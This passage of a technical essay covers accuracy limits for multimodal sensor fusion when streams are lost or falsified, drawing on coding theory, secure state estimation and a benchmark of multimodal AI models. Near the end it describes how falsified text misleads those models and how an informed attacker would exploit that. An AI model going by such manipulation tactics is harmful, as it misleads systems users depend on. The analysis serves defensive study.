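where h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probabilities P and 1 − P. The right-hand side is the most it could take to correct the guess. Someone would have to say whether it was wrong, which takes h(P) bits on average, and if so which of the other K − 1 answers was right.

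The pair (A,B) has K = 4 possible values, and the camera leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Fano's inequality then gives an error probability P of at least 0.19, which allows an accuracy of up to about 0.81. The best achievable accuracy is only 0.5, because the camera reveals A but the system has to guess B at random.

The limit is loose because the same amount of uncertainty can be distributed differently across answers and frames. If every camera reading gave one answer a probability of 0.81 and the other three about 0.063 each, the uncertainty would be 1 bit and the best accuracy 0.81. The actual camera rules out two answers and leaves the other two at 0.5 each, so the uncertainty is also 1 bit but the best accuracy is 0.5. If a third camera settled the answer in half of all frames and revealed nothing in the rest, the uncertainty would again average 1 bit, and the best accuracy would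 be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

*Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multi-Modal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) also gives a lower bound: the best accuracy is at least 2^(I(X;Y) − H(Y)), where X is whatever the system observes. In the three toy cases, the best accuracy is 1 when both streams work. The lower bounds after the loss of either stream are as follows:

| Target | Uncertainty left, bits | Lower limit on best accuracy | Fano's upper limit | True best accuracy |
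|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied in both streams | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two separate bits, one in each stream | 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits, one in each stream | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many papers use a simpler version of Fano's inequality, P ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1)/log₂K. For the two separate bits it gives P ≥ 0, which allows perfect accuracy. For a yes-or-no target it never rules out any level of accuracy, because the uncertainty about such a target cannot exceed 1 bit. Liang, Ling and colleagues applied the simpler version to estimated information in six real datasets, and in five of them the resulting ceiling on accuracy was above 100%. In the sixth, where the task is to identify the type of an app screen, the ceiling was 88% and the best trained model reached 51%. These ceilings are also calculated from estimates that contain errors, so a designer who wants to know how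 well a system can perform without its LiDAR will usually learn more by training a model without LiDAR data.

### Lost bits that cost no accuracy

Li and colleagues derive similar limits on the error rate with and without a missing stream, and conclude that losing a stream reduces accuracy more when that stream carries more complementary information. The limits rise with the complementary information, but the error rate may not change.

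The best achievable log loss always gets worse when a stream that adds information about Y is removed. Log loss scores a forecast by log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. The lowest average log loss that any rule can reach is H(Y|X), so losing stream 2 raises it by exactly I(X₂;Y|X₁). Cheng and colleagues use this connection to measure the worth of a set of streams by how much it reduces the best log loss compared with a constant forecast. A trained network can beat the minimum only by luck in the sample, so its log loss on test data also gives a lower bound on the information in its streams.

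Error rate depends only on whether the most probable answer is right. Suppose the camera's reading is the same in every frame and gives a probability of 0.9 that the road is clear. The LiDAR then changes this to 0.85 or 0.95, equally often. The camera's constant reading carries no information, so all 0.02 bits of the LiDAR's information are unique. But "clear" is the best answer at all three probabilities, so accuracy is 90% with or without the LiDAR.

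Losing unique information therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy, although the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues requires that the information matter for some decision. Suppose the penalty is 8 for missing a pedestrian and 1 for stopping unnecessarily. With the camera alone, the car should drive on, because the expected penalty per frame is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for driving on and 0.9 for stopping. With the LiDAR as well, the car should stop when the probability of a clear road is 0.85 and drive on when it is 0.95. The expected penalties are then 0.85 and 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which average 0.625. So losing the LiDAR raises the expected penalty by more than a quarter without changing accuracy on the original yes-or-no task.

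Measuring sensor failures in bits does not even rank them correctly by the harm they cause. The figures below assume three sensors that each err independently in a random 10% of frames, with a pedestrian present in half of all frames.

| Sensors working | Information, bits | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 97.2% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Removing one of three sensors reduces the information by 0.12 bits and accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, because a majority vote is no longer possible. Removing a second sensor reduces the information by another 0.21 bits but leaves accuracy unchanged.

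### A limit that changes with the scene

The leave-one-out loss is an average over all scenes, but a stream can be a perfect backup in some scenes and worthless in others. Suppose a car drives half the time by day and half at night. Its LiDAR always detects pedestrians correctly. Its camera does so by day but is no better than guessing at night. If the LiDAR fails, the loss is 0 bits by day and 1 bit at night. The best accuracy stays at 100% by day and falls to 50% at night, so the average of 75% describes neither condition.

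A camera that was wrong in a random quarter of frames would have the same average accuracy, but it would leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.5. The uncertainty is lower for the first car because it can detect when its camera is useless, so it can avoid driving at night until someone repairs the LiDAR.

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured how much one camera's value can vary. With clean images, a detector missed 4% of vehicles straight ahead and 14% of those 20 to 30 degrees to the side. Under the heaviest artificial noise, it missed 97%. These rates describe one detector, so they overstate how much evidence the images had lost.

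Xu and Sankar wanted to know how much of this a microphone array could replace. Their main setting is a blind junction where a building hides an approaching vehicle. The camera cannot see the vehicle, but noise from its engine and tyres bends around the corner and reaches microphones on the roof of the waiting car. They write the information about the hazard z as

I(z; sound, vision) = I(z; sound) + I(z; vision | sound)

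and treat the last term as irrecoverable when vision fails. This is the leave-one-out identity with the camera as the lost stream. They then use the simpler form of Fano's inequality to limit how reliably sound alone can reveal whether a hazard is present and roughly where. For exact bearing and speed they use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be.

The analysis assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent given the true state, that the signals are regular enough for the Cramér–Rao bound to apply, and that something is blocking the view.

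The test used recordings from 56 microphones at five junctions. A hidden vehicle was approaching in 42 recordings, and 41 had no hazard. The system detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they came into view. A camera-only detector gave no warning because the vehicles were out of view. An earlier acoustic detector, modified to wait for a sustained signal, also detected 88% but gave 185 false alarms per hour, compared with 107 for the new system. The false-alarm comparison is weak because it is based on only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, and the 95% interval for the new system is 19 to 214 per hour.

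Xu and Sankar also degraded the video after the vehicle had come into view. The share of cases in which the camera alone could detect the hazard fell to 0.03, while the share for the combined system stayed above 0.87. While the building hid the vehicle, the microphones' evidence was unique because the camera had none. Once the vehicle was in view, both streams could reveal its presence, so this evidence was largely redundant and survived the loss of the camera.

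Direction estimates did not transfer as well to hidden vehicles. The median bearing error was 3.4 degrees when the vehicle was in view. When it was hidden, the strongest sound was reflected off the walls, and its direction depended on the junction, not on the side the vehicle was approaching from.

A working camera that shows an empty street also helps, because a vehicle that is audible but not visible is probably hidden. Suppose a sound is equally likely to come from a hidden vehicle or one in plain view. If the camera misses 4% of visible vehicles, an empty image raises the probability that the vehicle is hidden from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96%. If it misses 97%, the probability rises only to 1/(1 + 0.97), or 51%. The system of Xu and Sankar includes the miss rate in its calculation so that it does not treat an empty image from a blind camera as evidence of an empty road.

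All the figures above are for a stationary car. When the car was moving, its own noise interfered, and the system detected only 29% of hidden vehicles at the same false-alarm setting. Bicycles and electric vehicles are hard to hear even from a stationary car.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful in the conditions where a driver would most need a backup. Heavy rain can dirty the lens and raise the background noise at once, and Xu and Sankar acknowledge that their assumption then holds only approximately. They added artificial blur, darkness and noise only to the video, so the score of 0.87 applies when the camera fails alone, not when one cause degrades both streams.

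## Outvoting a corrupted stream that has not been identified

Unlike a known loss, an unidentified corruption requires the fusion rule to first determine which stream is false. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each output one bit, which is 1 if a pedestrian is present and 0 otherwise, and an attacker can rewrite either bit. If the camera outputs 1 and the LiDAR outputs 0, either a pedestrian is present and the LiDAR bit is false, or no pedestrian is present and the camera bit is false. Both sensors are perfectly accurate when not attacked, so the rule has no basis for choosing between them.

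The attacker can arrange this in every frame by changing the LiDAR's bit to 0 when a pedestrian is present and the camera's bit to 1 when the road is empty. The rule then always receives a 1 from the camera and a 0 from the LiDAR, so if pedestrians appear in half of all frames, it is right half the time. The figure is the same if the attacker can corrupt only one sensor, chosen in advance, and the designer does not know which, because any accuracy a rule gains when the camera is corrupted is lost when the LiDAR is.

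A known loss of either sensor would have left accuracy at 100%, because the two streams are purely redundant.

### Worst-case accuracy in the toy cases

The argument above works for any set of streams. If two situations with different right answers can produce the same readings, no rule can be right in both. The table applies this argument to the toy cases, where the bits are fair coin flips. The attacker can rewrite any one stream, and the fusion rule may use random numbers that the attacker cannot predict.

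| Target | Ceiling, one known loss | Ceiling, one unidentified corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied in two streams | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two separate bits, one in each stream | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits, one in each stream | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One bit, copied in three streams | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits, with their exclusive-or in a third stream | 1 | 1/3 |

For the two separate bits, the attacker leaves the readings alone in a third of frames, flips the camera's bit in another third and flips the LiDAR's bit in the rest. If the readings are (0,0), the true pair is equally likely to be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), so no rule can be right more than a third of the time. A rule that picks one of those three pairs at random is right exactly a third of the time against every attack. Without randomness, a rule can guarantee recovery of a true pair only if it outputs that pair for all three readings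 the attacker could produce. There are only four possible readings, so it can guarantee this for at most one of the four pairs.

With the exclusive-or, flipping either bit flips the answer. If an attacker flips the camera's bit with probability one half in each frame, the camera's readings carry no information, and the rule can do no better than guessing. Losing the camera has the same effect, so falsification is no worse than loss here.

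Three copies are safe because the two clean ones always agree, so the rule can follow the majority. In the last row, the answer can still be recovered after losing any one stream, but there is no majority to follow. If the streams output 0, 0 and 1, the third bit is not the exclusive-or of the first two, so a stream must be corrupted. Flipping any one of the three bits would make them consistent, and each flip gives a different pair as the answer. If an attacker always flips one stream at random, no rule can be right more than 1/3 of the time.

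### Detection and correction

One number from coding theory explains all five rows. The Hamming distance between two sets of readings is the number of streams in which they differ, and d is the smallest such distance between sets of readings that belong to different targets. It is 2 for the two copies, 1 for the separate bits and the exclusive-or, 3 for the three copies, and 2 for the last row.

If d is at least t + 1, an attacker who rewrites t streams cannot turn the readings for one target into valid readings for another. Any change that matters leaves a combination that could not have occurred naturally, so the system can detect it. But detection does not reveal which streams are false, and to correct the error the system needs d to be at least 2t + 1. If d were only 2t, some readings would be halfway between two targets, and an attacker could reach them from either target by rewriting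 t streams. When d is at least 2t + 1, only one target lies within t changes of what the system receives.

Surviving the known loss of t streams requires a distance of t + 1, the same as detecting t false ones. So a system that can correct one false stream must have enough spare evidence to survive the loss of any two. The leave-one-out loss cannot show whether it has enough, because that loss is zero with either two or three copies of the evidence. Here t is the number of streams affected, not the number of attacks, and one object in the road can corrupt several streams at once.

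### Sensors that measure different things over time

Sensors on a vehicle or in a factory rarely output copies of one bit. One may measure distance and another speed, and the laws of motion connect the two. Control engineers describe such a system without noise by two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state, for example the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and each row of C describes what one sensor measures. The attacker adds the vector a(t) to the readings. Its entries are zero for clean sensors and can take any value for the others. Braking and other control inputs would add another term, but the designer knows them and can subtract their effect. The system is observable if a record of clean readings over time determines the state.

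*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives this form of the theorem that matches the coding rule. A designer can recover the state under any attack on at most s sensors if and only if the system stays observable after removing any 2s sensors. The attacker may choose any s sensors but must keep to the same ones over time. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) states the same result for an attacker who knows the model, the state and every measurement, and can coordinate all the sensors he controls.

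The proof supposes that two different states, x and x′, can both explain the same sensor readings. The attacker controls one set of at most s sensors in the first explanation and a different set of at most s in the second. The sensors outside both sets are clean in either explanation, so their readings must fit both x and x′. Removing the two sets, at most 2s sensors in all, therefore leaves a system that cannot distinguish x from x′ and so is not observable. If the system stays observable after every such removal, two different states cannot both explain the readings.

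Conversely, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves x and x′ indistinguishable. The attacker splits those sensors into two halves. When the state is x, the attacker makes the first half produce the readings for x′, and when the state is x′, makes the second half produce the readings for x. The full set of readings is the same in both cases.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, derive the theorem from coding theory by treating each sensor's whole record as one symbol. In their example, a system with five sensors stays observable after any three are removed. Two states produce the same record in sensor 1 and different records in the other four. If sensors 2 and 3 fit the first state while 4 and 5 fit the second, the attacker may control either pair. The system therefore cannot correct an attack on two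 sensors, although it could detect one on three.

A smaller example has two sensors that measure the distance to the car ahead and one that measures only the rate at which that distance changes. An attacker adds 5 metres to one sensor's distance reading in every frame. Both distance sensors still show the same rate of change, which matches the third sensor's reading, so the third sensor can't be used to tell which distance is wrong. The theorem predicts this failure, because removing both distance sensors leaves only a measurement of the rate. The rate can still be recovered, since all three sensors provide it. Replacing the third sensor with one that measures distance would make the distance recoverable too.

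Shoukry and Tabuada point out that the theorem rules out recovery when half or more of the sensors are under attack, because removing twice that number would leave none. Recovery with s sensors under attack therefore requires at least 2s + 1 sensors in total, and that number is enough only if each sensor could determine the state alone.

Recovery can also be slow to compute, because the designer does not know which sensors are false and the number of possible groups grows quickly. With 15 sensors, 5 of them false, there are 3,003 possible groups. Mao and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist, and that even checking the 2s condition is hard. The matrix A splits the state's behaviour into modes, each tied to one of its eigenvalues, and they show that a fast method exists if at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe every mode. Mishra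 and colleagues used a logic solver to rule out many groups at once, which made the search about ten times faster for 15 sensors.

Detecting corrupted sensors requires half as many spare sensors as outvoting them. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove in *On Redundant Observability* that a system can detect any attack on q sensors that would change its estimate if and only if it could still determine the state with any q sensors removed. They also show that when measurement noise is bounded, an attack can go undetected only if it is small enough to do limited harm.

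Suppose three sensors measure the same distance, each to within 10 centimetres, and the system uses their average. Under the rule of Lee and colleagues, the system raises an alarm if any reading is more than √3 × 10, or about 17, centimetres from the average. Without an attack, no reading is ever that far from the average. If there is no alarm and at least one sensor is clean, the average is within about 17 centimetres of that sensor's reading, which is within 10 centimetres of the true distance. The error is therefore at most about 27 centimetres, even if the other two readings are false.

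### A weaker condition for a weaker attacker

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the 2s condition is stricter than necessary, and that it is enough for the system to stay observable after any s sensors are removed, even when more than half the sensors are under attack. The first step of the argument is sound. Some group of s sensors contains all the false ones, and discarding that group gives the true state, so discarding each possible group in turn produces a list of candidate states that includes the true one. But Liu acknowledges that nobody can pick out the true state if it appears on the list only once.

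Liu also argues that the older proofs are too cautious because they allow two attacks to affect 2s sensors between them, even though the set of attacked sensors stays the same over time. But the two attacks in those proofs come from alternative explanations of the same record, each with a different set of attacked sensors. The designer can be unable to tell which set is real even if both stay the same over time.

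To choose from the list, Liu proposes two methods. The first removes more than s sensors at a time and looks for a state that several of the remaining groups agree on. The second discards any candidate that does not evolve over time as the matrix A requires. Liu proves that the first fails if the attacker can make enough groups agree on a false state, and that the second fails if his readings imitate a state that evolves correctly. Liu considers this very hard, because the attacker would have to know the system, solve the necessary equations and coordinate changes to several sensors. Liu's methods work against an attacker who does not coordinate his readings, but the attacker in the paper by Mao and colleagues can do all of this, so the methods do not contradict the 2s theorem.

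An attacker can defeat the second method just by adding constants to sensor readings, which requires no knowledge of the system. In one of Liu's examples, the true state is a position of 1 and a speed of 2, and each of three sensors measures the position plus some multiple of the speed. The attacker adds 2 to one sensor's readings and 3 to another's. Taken separately, the sensors then give three candidate states, with positions of 1, 3 and 4 and the same speed of 2. Liu uses the example only to show that the true state is among the candidates. But all three evolve exactly as the model requires, so the second method could not discard any of them however long it ran.

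Liu's main test has six sensors, each able to determine the state alone, and four of them are under attack. The false signals are two large values near 2,000 and 3,000 and two large oscillations. They are uncoordinated, so the four false sensors give four different states, while the two clean ones agree, and both methods find the true state. If the attacker had made all four sensors imitate the same false state, that state would have won four to two.

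One version of the first method is guaranteed to work whenever the groups that must give the true state outnumber all the others. With q sensors and groups of s + τ removed at a time, Liu writes this as C(q, s+τ) < 2C(q−s, τ), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The inequality can hold only if τ is at least s. The system must then stay observable after at least 2s sensors are removed, which is the same condition as before.

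### Voting with noisy sensors

A corrupted sensor is harder to identify when the other sensors also make mistakes. In the earlier example, each sensor is right in 90% of frames, independently of the others. Suppose an attacker has taken over one of them in advance and knows the truth and every other reading before he chooses his own.

If an attacker makes one of three sensors report the wrong answer, a majority vote is right only when both clean sensors are right, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of frames. With one of five sensors corrupted, at least three of the four clean ones have to be right, which happens in 94.8% of frames. If the attacker controls two of the five, all three clean sensors have to be right, and the figure falls to 72.9%. The table compares these figures with those for known losses.

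| | Three sensors | Five sensors |
|---|---|---|
| All working | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| One known loss | 90% | 97.2% |
| One falsified, majority vote | 81% | 94.8% |
| Two known losses | 90% | 97.2% |
| Two falsified, majority vote | 0% | 72.9% |

An attacker who corrupts two of three sensors controls every majority vote, and the system would do better by guessing without using the sensors.

The figures also depend on when the attacker chooses which sensor to falsify. If he could read all three first, he would wait for frames in which one was already wrong and flip one of the other two. The vote would then be right only when all three sensors were right before the attack, which happens in 72.9% of frames. Mishra and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice of sensors is fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has tampered with a particular device but less so for someone who has broken into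 the computer that receives all the readings.

No rule for three sensors can guarantee more than the 81% that a majority vote achieves against an attacker with a fixed target. Such an attacker can hold any rule to this limit by picking a sensor at random at the outset and then making every vote split two to one. To do this, the attacker makes the corrupted sensor give the wrong answer if at least one clean sensor is right, and the right answer if both are wrong.

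Suppose the first two sensors output 0 and the third outputs 1. The majority is right if the third sensor is the corrupted one and both clean sensors are right. The minority is right if one clean sensor is wrong and the attacker has matched its output, or if both are wrong and the attacker has made the corrupted sensor output the correct value. Because the attacker chose the sensor at random, each pattern of votes is equally likely, and in each the majority has an 81% chance of being right and the minority 19%. A rule therefore loses accuracy if it ever follows the minority. Since no rule can average more than 81% over the three possible targets, none can guarantee more than 81% against the worst of them.

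This is lower than the 90% that a single sensor achieves alone. A designer who could fully protect one sensor would do better to rely on it alone than to let a false sensor join the vote. Independent errors also help the attacker. If all three sensors made the same mistakes in the same frames, accuracy would be 90% both on clean data and with one sensor falsified, because the two clean sensors would always agree and decide the vote. With independent errors, accuracy rises to 97.2% on clean data but falls to 81% in the worst case.

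A longer record can close the gap between falsification and known loss. Mishra and colleagues consider noisy sensors that measure a moving state over many time steps. Their method tests the groups of sensors that remain when any k are discarded. It runs a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a state from noisy measurements, on each group and checks whether the readings differ from the filter's estimate by more than noise alone would explain. It uses the first group that passes.

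They prove that if the system meets the 2k condition, the average squared error over a long enough period is at most an arbitrarily small margin above that of an ideal system that knows which k sensors are false, in the case where losing those k increases the error most. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why this holds when the state is a single number. With at least 2k + 1 sensors, any group that passes contains at least one clean sensor, and an estimate that stays close to a clean sensor for long enough must be close to the truth. False sensors in the group do little harm because they can remain there only by agreeing with the clean one.

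In a simulation with five sensors, two of them false, only the group of three clean sensors passed the test. The false signals were random, which makes this an easy case, but the proof also covers an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the model and the noise statistics. It assumes that the attacker cannot predict the clean sensors' future noise and that the motion model is correct. A car that must decide in a single frame whether to brake cannot wait for such a record, so the 81% figure is more relevant to it.

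### Declining to answer

A system that is allowed to abstain only has to detect a false stream, not correct it. With two perfect copies, it can answer when they agree and abstain when they differ. It is then never wrong, but an attacker can make it abstain in every frame. Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of abstaining. A car can slow down or hand control to the driver, but an attacker could then stop it at will. With the separate bits or the exclusive-or, abstaining does not help against a false stream, because every combination of readings is valid and the system cannot detect the false one.

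Suppose the system answers only when all three noisy sensors agree. On clean data it answers in 73% of frames and is wrong in 0.1% of all frames. An attacker who controls one sensor can produce a wrong answer only when both clean sensors are wrong, which happens in 1% of frames. Under a majority vote, the attacker can produce one in 19% of frames.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested whether ten AI models that take video, audio and text abstain when they should. Each test item begins with three streams that show the same subject, such as a barking dog. People shown one stream at a time recognised the subject 93% to 95% of the time, so the streams are close to three copies of the same information. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three streams with randomly chosen material about something else. Each item's question about the subject had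 one right answer, three wrong answers that would be right for other subjects, and an option to abstain. The researchers asked each of the 255 questions with all eight combinations of clean and replaced streams, once using real video and audio and once using generated video and audio.

The table gives the results for the generated version when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. Human annotators decided which response was correct for each item.

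| Streams replaced | Correct responses, mean of ten models | Abstentions, lowest and highest model | Items where abstaining was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.4% to 8.2% | 0% |
| One | 81.2% | 2.5% to 18.2% | 0% |
| Two | 61.6% | 5.0% to 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Three | 52.6% | 14.9% to 81.4% | 97.6% |

When one stream is replaced, the other two still agree, so a majority vote would give the correct answer and accuracy should not fall much. Replacing the audio hardly lowered accuracy (89.3%), and replacing the video lowered it moderately (83.9%), but replacing the text lowered it to 70.5%. The models often followed the false text even though the video and audio agreed with each other, an error that voting prevents. Training a network to detect the inconsistent stream is one way to reduce this error.

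The row for two replaced streams needs more caution. When three streams show three different things, the vote is tied, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the clean one. Yet the annotators almost never abstained. The answer options probably broke the tie, since a false stream can be ignored if its subject matches none of them. Al Nazi and colleagues also gave two of the models the same questions without options, and their accuracy with two streams replaced fell from about 66% to about 6%. They see this as evidence that the options had inflated the models' performance. But without options, even an ideal system could not identify the clean stream among three conflicting ones, and abstentions were scored as wrong, so the drop reveals little about how well the models weigh evidence.

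When all three streams were replaced, abstaining was correct for almost every item, but no model abstained often enough. Gemini 2.0 came closest, abstaining on 81.4% of these items, but it also abstained on 18.2% of items with one stream replaced, where a majority was available. VideoLLaMA2 rarely abstained in either case. The models' confidence was a poor indicator of corruption. Gemini 2.5's average confidence was 99.7% with clean streams and 96.9% with all three replaced. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Gemini 2.0 became more accurate on clean items, but its share of correct responses on items with three streams replaced fell from 81.8% to 53.0%.

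The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the benchmark's replacements were random, so it measures average rather than worst-case accuracy. An attacker who knew how these models behave would always replace the text, using text that matches one of the wrong options.

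## Using extra sensors for new evidence or for repeated evidence

A designer with a fixed number of sensors can have each one measure something new, or have some repeat what the others measure. Suppose a car has three detectors that each output one bit, and each lane of the road is blocked half the time, independently of the others. If each detector watches a different lane, the car learns the state of three lanes, but it knows nothing about a lane whose detector has failed. If all three watch the same lane, the car learns about only that lane, but a majority vote still works when one detector is wrong. As a compromise, one detector can watch lane a, another can watch lane b, and the third can output the exclusive-or of the two lanes' states.

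| Outputs of the three detectors | Bits about the road | Known losses survived | False streams detected | False streams corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, exclusive-or of a and b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, a, a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last three columns follow from d, the smallest Hamming distance between readings for different targets. For the three designs, d is 1, 2 and 3.

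A theorem of coding theory, the Singleton bound, limits how much a set of streams can carry at a given distance. If there are n streams and each can take q values, the number of targets M that they can tell apart satisfies

M ≤ q^(n − d + 1)

The bound holds because the readings for any two targets differ in at least d streams, so they still differ in at least one after any d − 1 streams are deleted. Each target therefore has its own combination of values in the remaining n − d + 1 streams, which limits the number of targets to q^(n − d + 1). For three one-bit streams, the number of bits carried plus d is at most 4. All three designs meet this bound exactly, with sums of 3 + 1, 2 + 2 and 1 + 3. No arrangement of three one-bit detectors could report on two lanes and also correct a false stream.

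The bound also shows how much each kind of protection reduces the evidence a system can carry. With n streams, the system can carry at most n − s streams' worth of evidence if it has to survive s known losses, and at most n − 2t if it has to correct t false streams.

The bound permits some designs that do not exist. For example, it allows four one-bit detectors to report on two lanes and correct one false stream. But each of the four possible targets would need its own five sets of readings: the correct one and the four that differ from it in one stream. That requires 20 sets, and four bits have only 16 combinations. A design does exist if each stream can take three values instead of two. Two streams output numbers a and b, and the other two output the remainders of a + b and a + 2b after division by 3. Together, the four streams distinguish nine targets and can correct any one false stream.

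### A backup that no pair of streams reveals

In the exclusive-or design, any two detectors' outputs have zero mutual information and, under the Bertschinger definition, zero redundancy about the target. Any two outputs still determine the state of both lanes, so the leave-one-out loss is zero for all three detectors. A designer who looked for backups by comparing sensors two at a time would not find any.

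Pairwise comparison can also make a detector seem backed up when it is not. Suppose each detector outputs one bit for a lane that all three cover and one bit for a lane that only it covers, and the car needs information about all four lanes. Every pair shares 1 bit about the target, but losing any detector still loses 1 bit. The leave-one-out loss is right in both examples because it compares a stream with all the others at once.

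To correct a false stream, however, the system must be able to do without any two streams, so the designer also has to measure the information lost when two are removed together. That loss is 1 bit in the exclusive-or design and zero with three copies, although the leave-one-out loss is zero in both.

### Where real sensors differ from codes

All of this assumes perfect sensors. If each detector in the exclusive-or design is instead wrong in a random 10% of frames, the three outputs contradict each other in 24% of frames without any attack, so a contradiction is only weak evidence of tampering. The third detector also stops improving the answer, because the best rule gets both lanes right in 81% of frames with either all three detectors or any two. Each detector's leave-one-out loss rises from zero to 0.33 bits, but those bits only help to identify the doubtful frames.

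The designer of a code chooses how its symbols depend on one another, but a car designer has to accept whatever overlap the sensors physically have. No ordinary sensor measures the exclusive-or of two lanes. The closest natural equivalent is a physical law that links several measurements. For example, where one pipe splits into two, the inflow equals the sum of the outflows, so the readings of any two flow meters determine the third. No such exact law connects everything a camera and a LiDAR measure, and their overlap changes from one object to the next, as the traffic cones in Cao and colleagues' data illustrate.

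Real streams also differ in capacity. The Singleton bound assumes equal capacities, but its proof extends to unequal ones. A system that must survive the loss of any one stream can recover no more bits than the remaining streams can hold when the largest is lost. For example, a radar that returns a few dozen points cannot back up everything in a camera image.

Engineers have more control over the features that a neural network extracts from each stream, and they disagree about whether those features should overlap.

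### Removing the overlap

Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-modal Task-oriented Communications with Redundancy-aware Representations*, argue that sending the same evidence twice wastes bandwidth and makes a system less robust. Their system judges the sentiment of video clips from text, sound and images, with a radio link between the sensors and the final classifier. It compresses each stream into features Z and penalises the sum

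I(Z_image; Z_text) + I(Z_image; Z_audio) + I(Z_text; Z_audio)

For each term, a small network called a discriminator is trained to classify whether features come from the same clip or different clips, while the encoders learn to make it fail. Another network then merges the three sets of features into a single code for transmission.

The system performed well over noisy links. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 decibels, where the noise is stronger than the signal, it reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 79.4% on the MOSEI dataset, compared with 66.0% for the earlier system T-DeepSC. On the smaller MOSI dataset, over a fading link at −12 decibels, it correctly classified 73.6% of clips as positive or negative, compared with 63.3%.

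However, the noise affected the merged code, after all three streams had arrived intact. The result therefore covers random noise in the link, not a lost or falsified sensor. The two systems also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed. Fu and colleagues compared their system with a version that lacked the penalty, but they report the discriminator's performance, not the accuracy of the answers. Even if the discriminator does no better than guessing, the features may still be dependent, because the discriminator supplies only a lower bound on their mutual information. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* warns that lowering such a bound need not reduce the mutual information itself.

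Removing repetition between sensors can destroy the backup against a lost sensor, even though removing it and then protecting the merged code is a sensible way to use a noisy link. Suppose three streams carry copies of one bit, and each encoder adds its own independent noise. The features of two streams can then be independent only if at least one of them carries no information about the bit. When a penalty on dependence between the streams' features reaches zero, at most one stream's features can therefore carry information about the bit. If that stream fails, accuracy drops to 50%, although the raw copies would have allowed 100%.

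The exclusive-or design would avoid this damage because its pairwise penalty is already zero. Fu and colleagues penalise pairs because the dependence among all three streams is hard to estimate. This joint dependence is 1 bit in the exclusive-or design, so a system that minimised it would remove its backup as well.

*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* also cites experiments by Hadizadeh and colleagues in which object detection was more accurate when the mutual information between camera and LiDAR was lower. The three-lane design has the same advantage, since sensors that overlap less can give the car more information while they all work, but it also suffers most when a sensor fails.

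### Keeping the overlap for when a stream is missing

Nguyen, Kamboj and Do (2025), in *Robult*, take the opposite approach. They train one network for each stream and another that reads all the streams together. One part of the training pulls each stream's features towards the fused features, so that a single stream can supply as much of the shared evidence as possible. Alignment alone could erase information found in only one stream, so another part trains the network to rebuild each stream's original features from a shared and a private component.

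Every training example had all its streams, but only 5% had labels. In the hardest tests, the system received one identified stream, so the results cover cases where it is known which stream is missing. On a dataset of 101 kinds of food, its accuracy was 43.5% from text alone, 41.5% from the photograph alone and 44.6% from both. Networks trained with the same labels on text alone or photographs alone reached 32.1% and 29.6%, respectively. The system's single-stream tests also excluded the other stream, so its higher accuracy must have come from learning to interpret the remaining one better. On a dataset of hateful memes, where guessing scores 0.5, removing the rebuilding requirement lowered the score from 0.623 to 0.590 with text alone and from 0.596 to 0.582 with the image alone. The private component thus seems to help slightly.

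Hiding streams at random during training pursues the same aim without measuring any information. In the camera-LiDAR detector of *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), one phase of training supplies both sensors half the time, only the camera a quarter of the time and only the LiDAR a quarter of the time. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) describes a detector that trains with each sensor missing a third of the time. For a classifier trained on log loss, the lowest average loss under the half-and-quarters schedule is

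½ H(Y|C,L) + ¼ H(Y|C) + ¼ H(Y|L)

where C is the camera and L the LiDAR. An empty stream is easy to recognise, so a large enough network can learn the best rule for each of the three situations and minimise all three terms at once. In principle, then, preparing for a known loss costs no accuracy on intact data, and the network does not have to give up unique or synergistic information.

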